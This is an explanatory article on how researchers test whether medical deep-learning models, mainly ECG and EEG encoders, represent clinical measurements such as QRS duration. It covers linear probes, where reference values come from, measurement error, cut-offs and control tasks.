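# Do medical deep-learning models represent clinical measurements internally? How concept-coverage tests are built and what they show

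## Clinical measurements, hidden units and the three claims that get confused

Medical deep-learning models turn a recording, a scan or a patient record into a diagnosis or a risk score, computing thousands of unlabeled intermediate numbers along the way. A concept-coverage test compares these numbers with quantities that clinicians use, such as the duration of a wave on an electrocardiogram (ECG), and measures the share of those quantities that researchers could recover from the intermediate numbers.

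In left bundle branch block, the pathway that carries the electrical signal to the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, conducts badly or not at all, so the left side contracts late. *Analysis of a Deep Learning Model for 12-Lead ECG Classification* (Bender, Beinecke and colleagues, 2022) examined a neural network that Ribeiro and colleagues had trained on more than two million Brazilian ECGs. The network returns a probability for left bundle branch block and for five other abnormalities. The American diagnostic criteria, in *AHA/ACCF/HRS Recommendations for the Standardization and Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram* (Surawicz, Childers and colleagues, 2009), require the QRS complex, the part of the trace that the ventricles produce, to last at least 120 milliseconds in adults. They also list other signs, including a broad notched or slurred R wave in the leads that face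 the left side of the heart. The network's probability alone doesn't show whether it computed the QRS duration or detected the notch, which often accompanies a wide QRS complex, without representing the duration at all.

### What clinicians measure

A standard resting ECG uses ten electrodes to record the heart's electrical activity from twelve directions, called leads. Each normal heartbeat produces a P wave as the upper chambers activate, a QRS complex as the ventricles activate, and a T wave as the ventricles recover. Clinicians measure the duration of these parts, their height in millivolts (mV), and the axis, the average direction of ventricular activation in the frontal plane. The adult limits below come from Surawicz and colleagues; *Precision Medicine for Electrocardiogram Interpretation*, a review by Namjouyan, Sejdić and colleagues (2025); and, for the P wave, *Are ECG changes in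 heart-healthy individuals of various ages*.

| Measurement | What it covers | Usual adult range |
|---|---|---|
| P-wave amplitude | height of the P wave | under 0.25 mV |
| PR interval | start of the P wave to start of the QRS complex | 120–200 ms |
| QRS duration | start to end of the QRS complex | up to 110 ms; average 95 ms in 725 healthy men |
| QT interval, corrected for heart rate | start of the QRS complex to end of the T wave | above 330 ms and below 450 ms (men) or 460 ms (women) |
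| ST elevation | height of the trace just after the QRS complex | under 0.1 mV in most leads |
| QRS axis | average direction of ventricular activation | −30° to 90° |

These limits are conventions, and experts differ over them. Namjouyan and colleagues accept a QRS duration of up to 120 ms as normal, while Surawicz and colleagues set the limit at 110 ms. For left bundle branch block, *Strauss‐Defined LBBB Identifies Patients With Improved Outcomes After CRT‐D* compares six published definitions. Five use a 120 ms threshold, while Strauss and colleagues require 130 ms in women and 140 ms in men. They wanted a more specific diagnosis. According to *Cardiac Resynchronization Therapy and Conduction System Pacing*, they noted that nearly a third of patients who met the traditional criteria lacked the matching activation pattern when physicians mapped the heart from inside. A model could therefore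 represent QRS duration accurately and still disagree with one hospital's labels, which is a good reason to test measurements and diagnoses separately.

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity at the scalp. The signal has no repeating beat to measure, so the standard measurement is band power, the strength of the signal within a frequency range such as the alpha band (roughly 8 to 13 cycles per second). *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) compiles 63 hand-crafted EEG features, which also cover wave shape, signal complexity and relations between channels. On a scan, the comparable features are the organ in view and the presence and size of a lesion. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, looked for such concepts in models of CT and MRI images and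 found anatomy, scan type, imaging plane and patient demographics. Their images exclude pathological cases, so the findings do not extend to lesions.

### Layers, units and foundation models

An older ECG machine follows rules that people wrote, so anyone can look up what it measures. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* gives the example of a machine that measures the PR interval and reports first-degree heart block when the interval exceeds 200 ms. A deep network instead learns its criteria from examples.

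In outline, a deep-learning model computes its output in layers. Each layer takes the previous layer's numbers, forms many weighted sums of them and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to their targets. The numbers a layer computes for a given input are its activations, and together they make up the layer's representation of that input. A unit is a single coordinate of the layer.

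Duan, Al-Kindi and Naik (2026), in *CADENCE*, studied CSFM, an ECG network with six layers of 768 units each. CSFM cuts every lead into 100 pieces of 100 ms, and each layer computes 768 activations for each piece. With twelve leads, that makes about 920,000 numbers per layer for one ECG. Researchers usually reduce these to one average or maximum per unit before testing.

CSFM is a foundation model, a large network pretrained on a broad, mostly unlabelled collection so that others can reuse it for many tasks. During pretraining, such a network typically has to fill in hidden stretches of signal or match recordings that belong together. Neither task requires QRS durations as labels, so the network normally learns whatever it represents about QRS duration without explicit training on that measurement. A hospital or laboratory can then freeze the resulting encoder, keeping its weights fixed,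 and train a small classifier on top.

### Decodable, localised, used

The claim that a model "represents" the QRS duration may mean three things. The duration is *decodable* if researchers can predict it from the whole representation. It is *localised* if they can predict it from a single unit or a single feature (one entry in a dictionary that a separate small network learns from the activations). The model *uses* the duration if its output changes when researchers remove or alter the information about the duration in the representation.

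Researchers usually test decodability with a linear probe, a linear regression or classifier fitted to frozen activations. *MS-ECG-FM* (2026) describes it as the leading way to compare encoders with different designs. Freezing is essential because further training can change what the encoder represents. In *Benchmarking ECG FMs* (2025), eight pretrained encoders predicted QRS duration with an average error of 7.2 to 8.8 ms, against 15.5 ms for the baseline, but training for that task also altered the encoders. A network trained directly on the task did just as well, at 7.1 ms. These errors therefore do not establish that pretraining had already made the duration decodable.

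Anything localised is also decodable, since the whole representation includes the single unit. Otherwise the claims come apart, as three invented networks show.

Suppose a layer has two units, where unit A is the overall height of the trace plus the QRS duration and unit B is the height minus the duration, in arbitrary units. A patient with height 300 and duration 140 produces 440 and 160, and a patient with height 400 and duration 90 produces 490 and 310. If height varies far more than duration across patients, both units mostly track height. Here, A is higher for the second patient even though the duration is shorter. Half the difference between A and B gives the duration for each patient, 140 and 90, so the duration is decodable from the two units together but not localised in either one. If the network predicts a block whenever A exceeds B by 240 or more, which means a duration of at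 least 120, it also uses the duration.

Real encoders show similar mixing. Duan and colleagues tested how well the last layer of CSFM distinguishes 16 diagnoses, using a score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A linear probe on the whole layer averaged 0.93, while the best single unit for each diagnosis averaged only 0.78. The researchers attribute the mixing to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. Sparse autoencoders try to undo this.

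In another network, unit A equals the QRS duration to the millisecond, and unit B is 1 if the R wave has a notch and 0 if not. The output gives B a large weight and A a weight of zero. A probe can read the duration perfectly from a single unit, yet overwriting A with 95 for every patient changes no diagnosis, and the network will report a block in a patient with a notched R wave and a narrow QRS complex. This is the case that should worry the cardiologist, because the network would get a perfect score on a test that only reads activations. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* suggests that this gap between what can be decoded and what the network uses is common in practice. Of 945 combinations of model, task and EEG feature, 847 met its criterion for decodability, but erasing the feature's trace lowered performance on the task, by its statistical criteria, in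 only 648.

A model can also use a measurement that a linear probe fails to detect. Suppose that half of all recordings arrive with their polarity reversed, regardless of the patient's condition. One unit stores the duration as positive for normal recordings and negative for reversed ones, so 140 ms becomes +140 or −140. The next layer drops the sign and reports a block at 120 or more. Every diagnosis depends on the duration, but a linear probe fails because a wider QRS complex raises the unit's value in half the recordings and lowers it in the other half. A probe that could take absolute values would recover the duration. A failed linear probe is therefore evidence against a linear encoding, but only weak evidence that the model ignores the measurement.

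### How researchers score a match

Pearson's correlation, r, is one of three statistics that recur in this literature. It measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. For example, if a unit's activations are 1, 2, 2 and 3 on ECGs with QRS durations of 80, 100, 120 and 140 ms, the correlation between activation and QRS duration is 0.95.

R² is the share of the variation in a measurement that a set of predictions accounts for. It equals one minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared deviations from the mean. Predictions of 90, 100, 120 and 130 ms for the same four ECGs give 1 − 200/2,000 = 0.90. R² can fall below zero on new patients, which means guessing the average would have been better. For a straight-line fit to one unit, judged on the data that produced the fit, R² is the square of r. An r of 0.3 therefore accounts for only 9%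 of the variation, which is easy to forget when a paper reports only correlations.

For a yes-or-no concept such as a diagnosis, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the diagnosis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. If two patients with a block score 0.9 and 0.4, and three without it score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the patient with the block scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

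These numbers mean little when they are calculated on the same data used to find the match, because some of the 768 units will follow QRS duration in a small sample by chance. Researchers therefore fit the probe on a training set, choose settings such as the layer on a validation set, and report results from a test set used for neither step.

Researchers should also divide the data by patient. Two ECGs from the same person share that person's anatomy and often the same illness, so a probe trained on one can score well on the other by recognising the person. In the benchmark *ECG-InterpBench*, Duan (2026) keeps each patient on one side of the split: 15,149 ECGs for training, 3,325 for validation and 3,325 from 2,862 patients for testing. *LEAP-LLM* (2026), by contrast, reports an AUROC of 0.991 for a frozen ECG encoder after a split by examination. Its 4,200 examinations are a random sample,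 so perhaps few patients appear twice, but the split does not rule out overlap. In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, Zare (2026) had to divide a Korean EEG collection by recording because it lacks general patient identifiers, and added a check on a smaller subset annotated as free of overlap.

### Why the question matters, and why saliency maps do not settle it

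Much of the interest comes from auditing models for shortcuts. A shortcut is a regularity that predicts the diagnosis in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease, such as the make of recorder used on the ward with the sickest patients. Duan points out that a shortcut in an encoder can spread to every model that shares it. Zare trained linear probes to tell which of two datasets an EEG came from and reached an AUROC of 1.000 with each of five encoders, while probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near 0.5. A recording's origin can therefore be decoded, but this does not show that any diagnostic model uses it. Because the datasets differ in equipment, processing and patients, Zare does not claim to know which difference the probes used.

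Clinicians have a more practical motive. Wesp and colleagues observe that physicians must justify their decisions and detect failures, but encoders store information in a form that physicians cannot question or verify. If researchers could show where a network represents the QRS duration and that its output depends on this value, a cardiologist could compare the network's value with the one on the ECG. How much trust that would justify is debatable.

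Other researchers hope to learn cardiology from the models. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* (Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus, 2026) describes a network that Attia and colleagues trained in 2019 to detect a weak left ventricle, one that ejects 35% of its blood or less with each beat. The network reached an AUROC of 0.93 from ordinary ECGs, in which a human reader cannot see the condition. For these researchers, the interesting result is a part of the representation that the model uses but that matches no known clinical measurement.

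Saliency maps are the more familiar way to explain such models. A saliency map scores each point of one input by its influence on one output. Bender and colleagues computed these scores for the Ribeiro network on 600 recordings, 200 of them with left bundle branch block, and averaged them over heartbeats. For left bundle branch block, the highest scores fell on the QRS complex, as expected from textbook descriptions. But the duration and height of a QRS complex, and any notch in it, all occupy the same stretch of the trace, so a high score there could reflect any of them. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that their maps cannot uniquely identify the features the network learned and contain no information about timing. Different methods of computing the maps also gave different results on the same data.

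In a concept test, researchers first choose a measurement, then check across thousands of patients whether the model's activations vary with it. If they also intervene, they check whether the output varies with it too. This can separate QRS duration from a notch, which a coloured patch on the trace cannot do, provided that the researchers have a trustworthy QRS duration for every recording.

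## The concept list and where its reference values come from

A concept test needs a list of concepts, called the concept inventory, and a reference value for each concept. For QRS duration, researchers usually take the value from software, because nobody has measured it by hand on hundreds of thousands of ECGs. Researchers settle both the list and the values before they examine the model, and both affect the score.

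### Choosing the list

Suppose a model represents eight of the ten concepts on a list, for a coverage of 80%. If clinicians also use ten other concepts and the model represents none of them, its coverage of all twenty is 40%. The test result would still be 80%, because the test includes only the concepts on the list.

The concept list depends largely on what software can measure. PTB-XL+, a public collection of ECG measurements, has 782 columns from one program, 702 from another and 529 from a third, according to *Interpretable detection of left ventricular hypertrophy using commercial ECG features*. Many columns repeat one measurement for each of the twelve leads. Duan tests 49 concepts from PTB-XL+ but only seven on a second collection, MIMIC-IV-ECG. A different encoder has the highest coverage there, though the patients differ as well as the list. Duan acknowledges that the inventory favours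 concepts that researchers can evaluate consistently across models and cohorts. It leaves out finer details of wave shape, changes over time and anything an expert would have to annotate. This may make the models look better than they are, since measurements that software extracts reliably are probably also among the easier ones for a network to learn.

The inventory that Duan and colleagues use in CADENCE includes a wide QRS complex but not the notched R wave, the other sign of left bundle branch block discussed earlier. They report features that respond to a notch at the end of the QRS complex, but they describe such wave-shape features as an emergent class rather than a fixed list. Finding a notch feature therefore counts as a discovery, but not finding one isn't recorded as a failure. The inventory names 20 diagnoses and the published results for individual diagnoses cover 16, but the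 two sets only partly overlap. For example, the inventory lists ST elevation, a main sign of an acute heart attack, in 8.5% of the cohort, but there is no separate result for it.

### PTB-XL, PTB-XL+ and MIMIC-IV-ECG

Most of the ECG work in this area relies on two collections of ten-second, twelve-lead recordings.

| | PTB-XL with PTB-XL+ | MIMIC-IV-ECG |
|---|---|---|
| ECGs | 21,799 | 800,035 |
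| Patients | 18,869 | 161,352 |
| Period | 1989–1996 | 2008–2019 |
| Diagnoses | 71 standard statements, mostly from cardiologists' reports | machine-written reports, with cardiologists' reports for some ECGs |
| Measurements | three analysis programs | the ECG machine's own wave timings |

Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues (2020) describe where the labels came from in *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset*. A cardiologist wrote the first report for 67% of the original 21,837 records, the ECG device wrote it for 31%, and the rest had none. The team converted these reports into 71 statements: 44 diagnoses, 19 statements about wave shape and 12 about rhythm, with four counting as both diagnosis and shape. For many records, a second cardiologist then reviewed the first reading but did not make an independent one, so Wagner and colleagues claim only a single human validation.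 They cannot confirm even that for 26% of the records, which they kept out of the two tenths of the data they recommend for validation and testing.

PTB-XL has no interval measurements. The most similar information it has is the heart's axis, given as a category such as "left axis deviation" for 61% of the records. *PTB-XL+, a comprehensive electrocardiographic feature dataset* (Strodthoff, Mehari and colleagues, 2023) adds measurements from three programs run on the recordings. Two are commercial programs, GE Healthcare's 12SL and the University of Glasgow's Uni-G, which combine the beats of a recording into one typical beat and take most of their measurements from it. The third, the open-source ECGDeli, measures every beat separately, and PTB-XL+ gives the median. If a measurement taken in several leads is counted once, 13 measurements are available from all three programs and 39 from at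 least two. The tables cover nearly every record, although individual entries can be empty.

PhysioNet's *MIMIC-IV-ECG* comes from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The counts in the table come from ECGBench's *MIMIC-IV-ECG*. For each recording, the measurement file contains the machine-generated text, the time between heartbeats, and the times in milliseconds at which waves start and end, which can be subtracted to get intervals. In a sample of 100,000 of these ECGs, Duan found complete measurements for only 54,591.

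### Formulas and outlines

Some reference values come from a formula. *Learning General Representation of 12-Lead ECG with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (Kim, 2024) defines heart rate in beats per minute as 60,000 divided by the time between beats in milliseconds, so a gap of 800 ms means 75 beats per minute. For EEG band power, a program splits the signal into its frequencies and adds up the power within the chosen band. An expert reading can't contradict the result, because the formula defines the quantity. But the band-power calculation also counts signals from outside the brain, such as the muscle activity that a clenched jaw adds to the higher bands.

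For scans, the reference value often comes from a segmentation mask, an outline of an organ or lesion drawn by a person or another program. Lesion size is the number of pixels inside the outline times the area of a pixel. Small disagreements about the edge can change this value noticeably. For example, a round lesion of 400 pixels, each 0.5 mm across, covers 100 mm². If a second reader draws the whole edge one pixel further out, the area becomes about 118 mm².

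### How well the sources agree

Strodthoff and colleagues correlated the three programs' measurements of the same ECGs. 12SL and Uni-G agreed very well on measurements that apply to the whole recording, and their values for most standard single-lead intervals and amplitudes correlated above 0.9. They agreed least on R′ and S′, the second upward and downward deflections within the QRS complex, which are harder to detect and which the programs may define differently. ECGDeli agreed well with both commercial programs on many intervals and reasonably well on R and T amplitudes. It agreed least with them on P, Q and S amplitudes. A low score for P-wave amplitude could therefore be due to the reference values as easily as to the model.

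These figures measure agreement between programs. Without hand measurements in the comparison, they cannot establish how many milliseconds a program is off.

For diagnoses, Strodthoff and colleagues could compare 12SL's automatic statements with the human labels in PTB-XL. They measured agreement on 94 shared terms using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of yes-or-no labels are identical and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. The median coefficient was 0.45.

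| Diagnosis | ECGs with the PTB-XL label | ECGs with the 12SL label | Matthews coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | 1,514 | 1,396 | 0.89 |
| Complete left bundle branch block | 536 | 566 | 0.88 |
| First-degree atrioventricular block | 793 | 1,240 | 0.52 |
| Left ventricular hypertrophy | 2,132 | 1,256 | 0.44 |
| Prolonged QT interval | 117 | 636 | 0.18 |
| Low QRS voltage | 182 | 356 | 0.12 |

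For the prolonged QT interval, these numbers imply that both sources applied the label to only about 50 of the same ECGs. Testing whether a model represents "prolonged QT" is therefore almost a different test depending on whose labels the researchers use. The choice of labels also affects measured accuracy. A network that Strodthoff and colleagues trained on 12SL labels reached an average AUROC of 0.939 against 12SL labels and 0.867 against PTB-XL labels. One trained on PTB-XL labels reached 0.912 against PTB-XL labels and 0.867 against 12SL labels.

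### What measurement error does to a score

Errors in the reference values put a ceiling on the correlation that even a perfect feature can reach. Statisticians call this attenuation. If the software's errors are unrelated to the feature and to the true value, then

r(feature, software) = r(feature, truth) × r(software, truth).

Suppose true QRS durations vary across patients with a standard deviation of 18 ms and the software adds random errors with a standard deviation of 8.7 ms. Variances add, so the software's values have a standard deviation of √(18² + 8.7²), or about 20 ms, and their correlation with the true durations is 18/20 = 0.9. A feature that tracks the true duration perfectly would then have a correlation of 0.9 with the software's values, and one that has a correlation of 0.5 with the true duration would have a correlation of 0.45 with them.

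The loss matters most near a pass threshold. Duan counts a concept as covered when the correlation reaches 0.20. A feature that correlates 0.22 with the true duration would score 0.198 and fail. If the software's measurement of an amplitude correlates only 0.6 with the true value, a feature would need to correlate 0.33 with the true amplitude to pass. A model can therefore represent two concepts equally well, yet one passes and the other fails.

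The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the programs' accuracy. If two programs are equally accurate and make independent errors, the correlation between them is the square of each one's correlation with the truth. A correlation of 0.9 between them would then mean that each correlates about 0.95 with the truth. But 12SL and Uni-G both work from a combined beat and may make errors on the same recordings. Shared errors raise the correlation between the programs without making either more accurate, so 0.95 is an optimistic estimate.

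The ceiling also no longer applies if the feature shares the software's errors. Noise that makes the software place the end of the QRS complex too late may affect the network in the same way. A feature that reproduced all of the software's errors would score 1.0, higher than a feature that tracked the true value.

### Cut-offs and rare diagnoses

Researchers often turn a measurement into a yes-or-no concept. Duan and colleagues call a QRS complex wide at 120 ms or more, a PR interval long at 200 ms or more, and a corrected QT interval long at 460 ms or more. A QRS duration of 119 ms is then normal and one of 121 ms is wide, although they differ by only one sampling step at 500 samples per second. With the 8.7 ms error from the example above, software would measure a true duration of 121 ms as below the cut-off about 45% of the time. The single QT cut-off is also higher than the 450 ms upper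 limit given earlier for men, so a man with a corrected QT interval of 455 ms counts as normal in this inventory.

Cut-offs also discard information. A unit that switches on when QRS duration reaches 120 ms would score perfectly on "wide QRS" while giving the same value for 121 ms and 180 ms. Scoring well on the yes-or-no concept is therefore weaker evidence that the model represents the duration than scoring well on the duration itself.

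Diagnoses also need cut-offs. In PTB-XL, each diagnosis has a likelihood based on the wording of the report, from 15% for "cannot rule out" to 100% for "consistent with". In their comparison with 12SL, Strodthoff and colleagues treated a diagnosis as present if its likelihood was above zero, so an infarction that the cardiologist couldn't exclude counted the same as a definite one.

Rare diagnoses are harder still. PTB-XL has 16 ECGs with third-degree atrioventricular block, in which no signal passes from the upper to the lower chambers, so a test set with 15% of the records would contain two or three of them. If it contains two, an unrelated feature has a one in 10,000 chance of ranking both in the top 1% of recordings, which would give it an AUROC of at least 0.99. If researchers used the same test set to pick the best of 8,192 such features, and the features were independent, the best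 one would have about a 56% chance of doing this well.

Duan and colleagues filled their MIMIC-IV-ECG cohort with the rarest diagnoses first, up to 12,000 ECGs each. This leaves more rare cases to learn from, but the cohort no longer reflects how common each diagnosis is in a hospital. Two concepts, T-wave abnormality and nonspecific ST-T changes, still matched almost no reports, so the researchers dropped them from the analysis of diagnoses. Neither finding is rare. On PTB-XL, for example, 12SL labelled about one ECG in eight with a T-wave abnormality. The keywords probably didn't fit the wording of the MIMIC reports, in which case two common concepts were excluded for a reason unrelated to the model.

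### Missing values

Duan replaces each missing measurement with the training-set average. This keeps every record in the test but lowers the correlation. If values are missing at random, even a feature that tracks the measurement perfectly can have a correlation no higher than the square root of the share of values present. With 64% present, the ceiling is 0.8. If the measurements also come from software whose output correlates 0.9 with the true values, the ceiling falls to 0.72.

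However, values are seldom missing at random. In atrial fibrillation, the upper chambers quiver and produce no P wave, so there is no PR interval to measure. If missing values are replaced with the average, say 160 ms, a patient with atrial fibrillation is given a normal PR interval. A feature that takes an extreme value when the P wave is missing will then correlate less well with the PR interval, even if it is accurate in everyone else. Leaving these records out avoids the invented values, but the score then covers only patients whose ECGs the software could measure, who are probably healthier and have cleaner recordings.

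### When labels and feature names share a source

Duan and colleagues took their diagnoses from a keyword search of the machine-written MIMIC reports and their intervals from the same machine's measurements. Programs such as 12SL derive their diagnostic statements from their own measurements, so a program that overestimates a QRS duration can wrongly report both a wide QRS and a block. A feature that matches both has therefore not passed two independent tests.

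Naming features from the same reports used to label the data is also circular. Duan and colleagues trained a probe for premature ventricular contractions, extra beats that start in the ventricles, on labels from the reports. They then took the feature with the largest weight and found that the most over-represented report statement among the ECGs that activated it was "frequent premature ventricular contractions", which was about 90 times as common as expected. This confirms that the feature follows the report, but isn't evidence that the report was right. The researchers acknowledge the shared source and treat these statements as auxiliary.

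Their main safeguard is to name each feature by the lead and the part of the heartbeat where it activates, without using a diagnosis. They also had a language model write descriptions of the features. The paper is inconsistent about what this model was given. According to one passage, it received no report text, but the published prompt includes the over-represented report phrases as auxiliary context. In a separate check, adding the full report text barely changed how well the descriptions predicted a feature's activations. The median rank correlation went from 0.665 to 0.670.

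A stronger check is to change the source of the labels. Duan and colleagues' best single features averaged an AUROC of 0.825 on PTB-XL's five diagnostic groups, compared with 0.88 on the 16 diagnoses from MIMIC reports. Circularity need not explain the difference, because the PTB-XL groups are much broader than the MIMIC diagnoses. Their PTB-XL test of 49 measurements is less independent, because the values come from ECGDeli and GE's 12SL, and the MIMIC reports also come from a GE system. The PTB-XL diagnoses are less closely tied to that software, although an ECG device wrote the first report for nearly a third of the records.

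## Reading a measurement out of a layer with a linear probe

Once every recording has a reference value, researchers can fit a linear probe to test whether a measurement is decodable.

### Fitting the probe

For QRS duration, the procedure is:

1. Freeze the encoder.
2. Run every ECG through it, record one layer's activations and average them over time (pooling). This leaves one list of numbers, h, for each ECG, with 768 entries in an encoder such as CSFM.
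3. Rescale each unit to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, using the training patients only.
4. On the training patients, find the weights w and the constant b that bring the prediction w·h + b closest to the reference duration z. Here, w·h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results.
5. Repeat this for several layers and settings, and keep the combination that predicts best on the validation patients.
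6. Apply that probe to the test patients and report the error.

Step 4 often uses ridge regression, which chooses w and b to minimise

Σᵢ (zᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

The first term is the squared error summed over the training patients. The second is a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the squared weights, where λ is a number the researchers choose in step 5. Without a penalty, a probe with hundreds of weights puts large weights on units that happen to fit the training patients. A larger λ pulls the weights towards zero.

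The four ECGs from the earlier correlation example have activations of 1, 2, 2 and 3 in a single unit and QRS durations of 80, 100, 120 and 140 ms. If the unit is left unscaled for simplicity, the ridge weight is 60/(2 + λ). With λ = 0, the weight is 30, the constant is 50, and the predictions are 80, 110, 110 and 140 ms, for an R² of 0.90. With λ = 1, the weight falls to 20, the predictions become 90, 110, 110 and 130 ms, and R² falls to 0.80. The penalty always reduces accuracy on the training data, so it is useful only if it improves predictions for new patients.

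R² converts into milliseconds through the spread of the durations:

typical error = standard deviation × √(1 − R²)

The four durations have a standard deviation of 22.4 ms, so an R² of 0.80 means a typical (root-mean-square) error of 10 ms. That is enough to put the estimate for a patient with a duration of 115 ms on the wrong side of the 120 ms cut-off. In a group whose durations had a standard deviation of only 10 ms, the same error would give an R² of zero.

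For a diagnosis, researchers replace ridge regression with logistic regression, which turns the weighted sum into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)). They usually add the same kind of penalty and report the AUROC.

Step 5 matters because every extra layer is another chance of a lucky result. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, probed the successive stages of six EEG encoders. Across 36 comparisons, choosing the stage by its test score instead of its validation score raised the best result by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 at most.

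### Results from frozen ECG encoders

Kim pretrained an encoder, ECG-JEPA, to predict the representation of hidden parts of an ECG from the visible parts. One version hid random pieces and another hid longer blocks. Kim then froze both versions and four other pretrained encoders, and fitted linear regressions to predict heart rate and average QRS duration on PTB-XL.

| Encoder | Heart-rate error (beats per minute) | QRS error (ms) | Implied R² for QRS |
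|---|---|---|---|
| ST-MEM | 0.68 | 1.42 | 0.91 |
| ECG-FM | 2.67 | 1.73 | 0.86 |
| ECG-JEPA, random pieces | 0.50 | 1.89 | 0.85 |
| ECG-JEPA, blocks | 0.40 | 1.98 | 0.84 |
| SimCLR | 1.62 | 2.13 | 0.70 |
| KED | 1.16 | 2.64 | 0.69 |

The errors are average absolute differences from the reference value. The R² column follows from these errors, their standard deviations and the spread of QRS durations in the test set. SimCLR's average error is close to ECG-JEPA's, but its R² is much lower because it makes more large errors.

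Both measurements are clearly decodable here. Guessing the average QRS duration for everyone would give an error of about 5 ms if the durations are roughly normally distributed. But the test covers only normal ECGs, with an average QRS duration of 90 ms and a standard deviation of 6.2 ms. A duration of 120 ms is almost five standard deviations above that average, so the results do not show that the probes would work in patients with bundle branch block. The narrow range also makes these errors hard to compare with the 7 to 9 ms reported earlier for fine-tuned encoders. The reference values came from another neural network, which marks the start and end of each wave, and the probes may have learned some of its errors.

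How the encoders rank depends on the measurement. ECG-FM ranks last for heart rate but second for QRS duration. ST-MEM ranks first for QRS duration, but when Kim probed the same encoders for PTB-XL's diagnostic groups, ECG-JEPA had an AUROC of 0.912 and ST-MEM 0.882. A good score on diagnoses therefore doesn't reliably indicate which intervals an encoder represents best.

*LEAP-LLM* describes a system that passes ECG representations to a language model, which answers questions about the recording. It tests only diagnoses. The AUROC of 0.991 mentioned earlier is an average over seven classes, which range from 0.983 for first-degree atrioventricular block to 0.998 for sinus tachycardia, a fast but otherwise normal rhythm. These two classes depend mainly on the PR interval and the heart rate, so both measurements can probably be read from the encoder, at least precisely enough to tell whether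 a patient is above or below a cut-off.

A second test in the same paper probes the numbers that the language model receives and compares them with those in two competing systems, GEM and PULSE. On PTB-XL's five diagnostic groups, the average AUROC was 0.895 for LEAP-LLM, 0.821 for GEM and 0.761 for PULSE, which works from a picture of the ECG. The gap was widest for heart attacks, where the scores were 0.929, 0.831 and 0.642, respectively. The test used the same patients and the same kind of probe for all three systems, so the ranking is more informative than any score alone. But the test set had only 319 ECGs from a single random split.

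### Why a successful probe may prove little

An ECG trace already contains the QRS duration, since software can measure it from the trace. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a representation loses nothing from the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. An encoder that merely copied the ECG would therefore pass. Restricting the probe to a weighted sum partly guards against this. Heartbeats occur at different times in different recordings, so a fixed weighting of the raw voltages is unlikely to give the QRS duration. If a linear probe succeeds, some step between the input and the layer has probably rearranged the information.

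A linear probe's success doesn't necessarily come from what the network learned in training. In *Position*, Berger, Prakah-Asante and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to five pretrained ECG encoders and to an untrained network with random weights. The tasks included diagnosing rhythms, detecting structural heart disease and predicting patients' outcomes. The untrained network did as well as the leading pretrained encoders on many of them.

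A plausible explanation is that a random filter responds more strongly to some slopes and wave shapes than to others, so averaging its rectified output over the recording measures how much of them the ECG contains. A layer has hundreds of such filters, and a wide QRS complex changes many of their averages at once. Fitting a linear probe can then find the combination of averages that most closely tracks QRS duration.

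Some of the ties may only reflect small samples. Berger and colleagues note that 13 PTB-XL labels have fewer than ten positive examples in the standard test set, too few to tell two similar encoders apart. Their tasks also don't include intervals. Kim did not test an untrained encoder, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy on QRS duration came from pretraining.

Jeon and colleagues found similar results for EEG. They compared each pretrained encoder with an untrained copy of the same design. For half of the models, the untrained copy recognised sleep stages and emotions at least as well. No encoder recognised emotions or imagined movements better than a simple classifier based on the power in five frequency bands.

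A probe on a wide layer can also fit its training data by chance. If an ordinary regression without a penalty uses k units unrelated to the measurement, its expected R² on n training patients is about k/(n − 1). With 768 units and 1,000 patients, a probe would reach about 0.77 on randomly shuffled durations. With the 15,149 training ECGs in Duan's benchmark, it would reach about 0.05. The LEAP-LLM comparison used 4,096-dimensional representations and only 1,274 training ECGs, so a linear classifier could almost certainly have fitted any set of training labels perfectly, and only its test score is evidence.

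### Control tasks, shuffled targets and untrained encoders

Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to estimate how much of a score comes from the probe itself. They probed ELMo, a language model, for the part of speech of each word. They also used a control task, in which they assigned each distinct word a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can only learn these random labels by memorising the one for each word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

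| Probe and representation | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, ELMo layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The small neural network is no better than the linear probe at the real task, but it can memorise almost any labelling. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. The last two rows are more relevant to ECG encoders. The probe on ELMo's second layer is barely more accurate than the one on an untrained network. Its higher selectivity suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words, while the one on ELMo used something the model had learned.

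Other researchers have questioned what control tasks measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best possible model for such a task is a pure memoriser, and that the task is unlike real language because a word like "love" would always be a noun or always a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe that had looked the most selective in other tests scored 74% on the control task, less than 20 points below its accuracy on the real task. The paper therefore questions the assumption that only the probe can account for success on random labels, since a representation that keeps words easy to tell apart also makes memorising easier.

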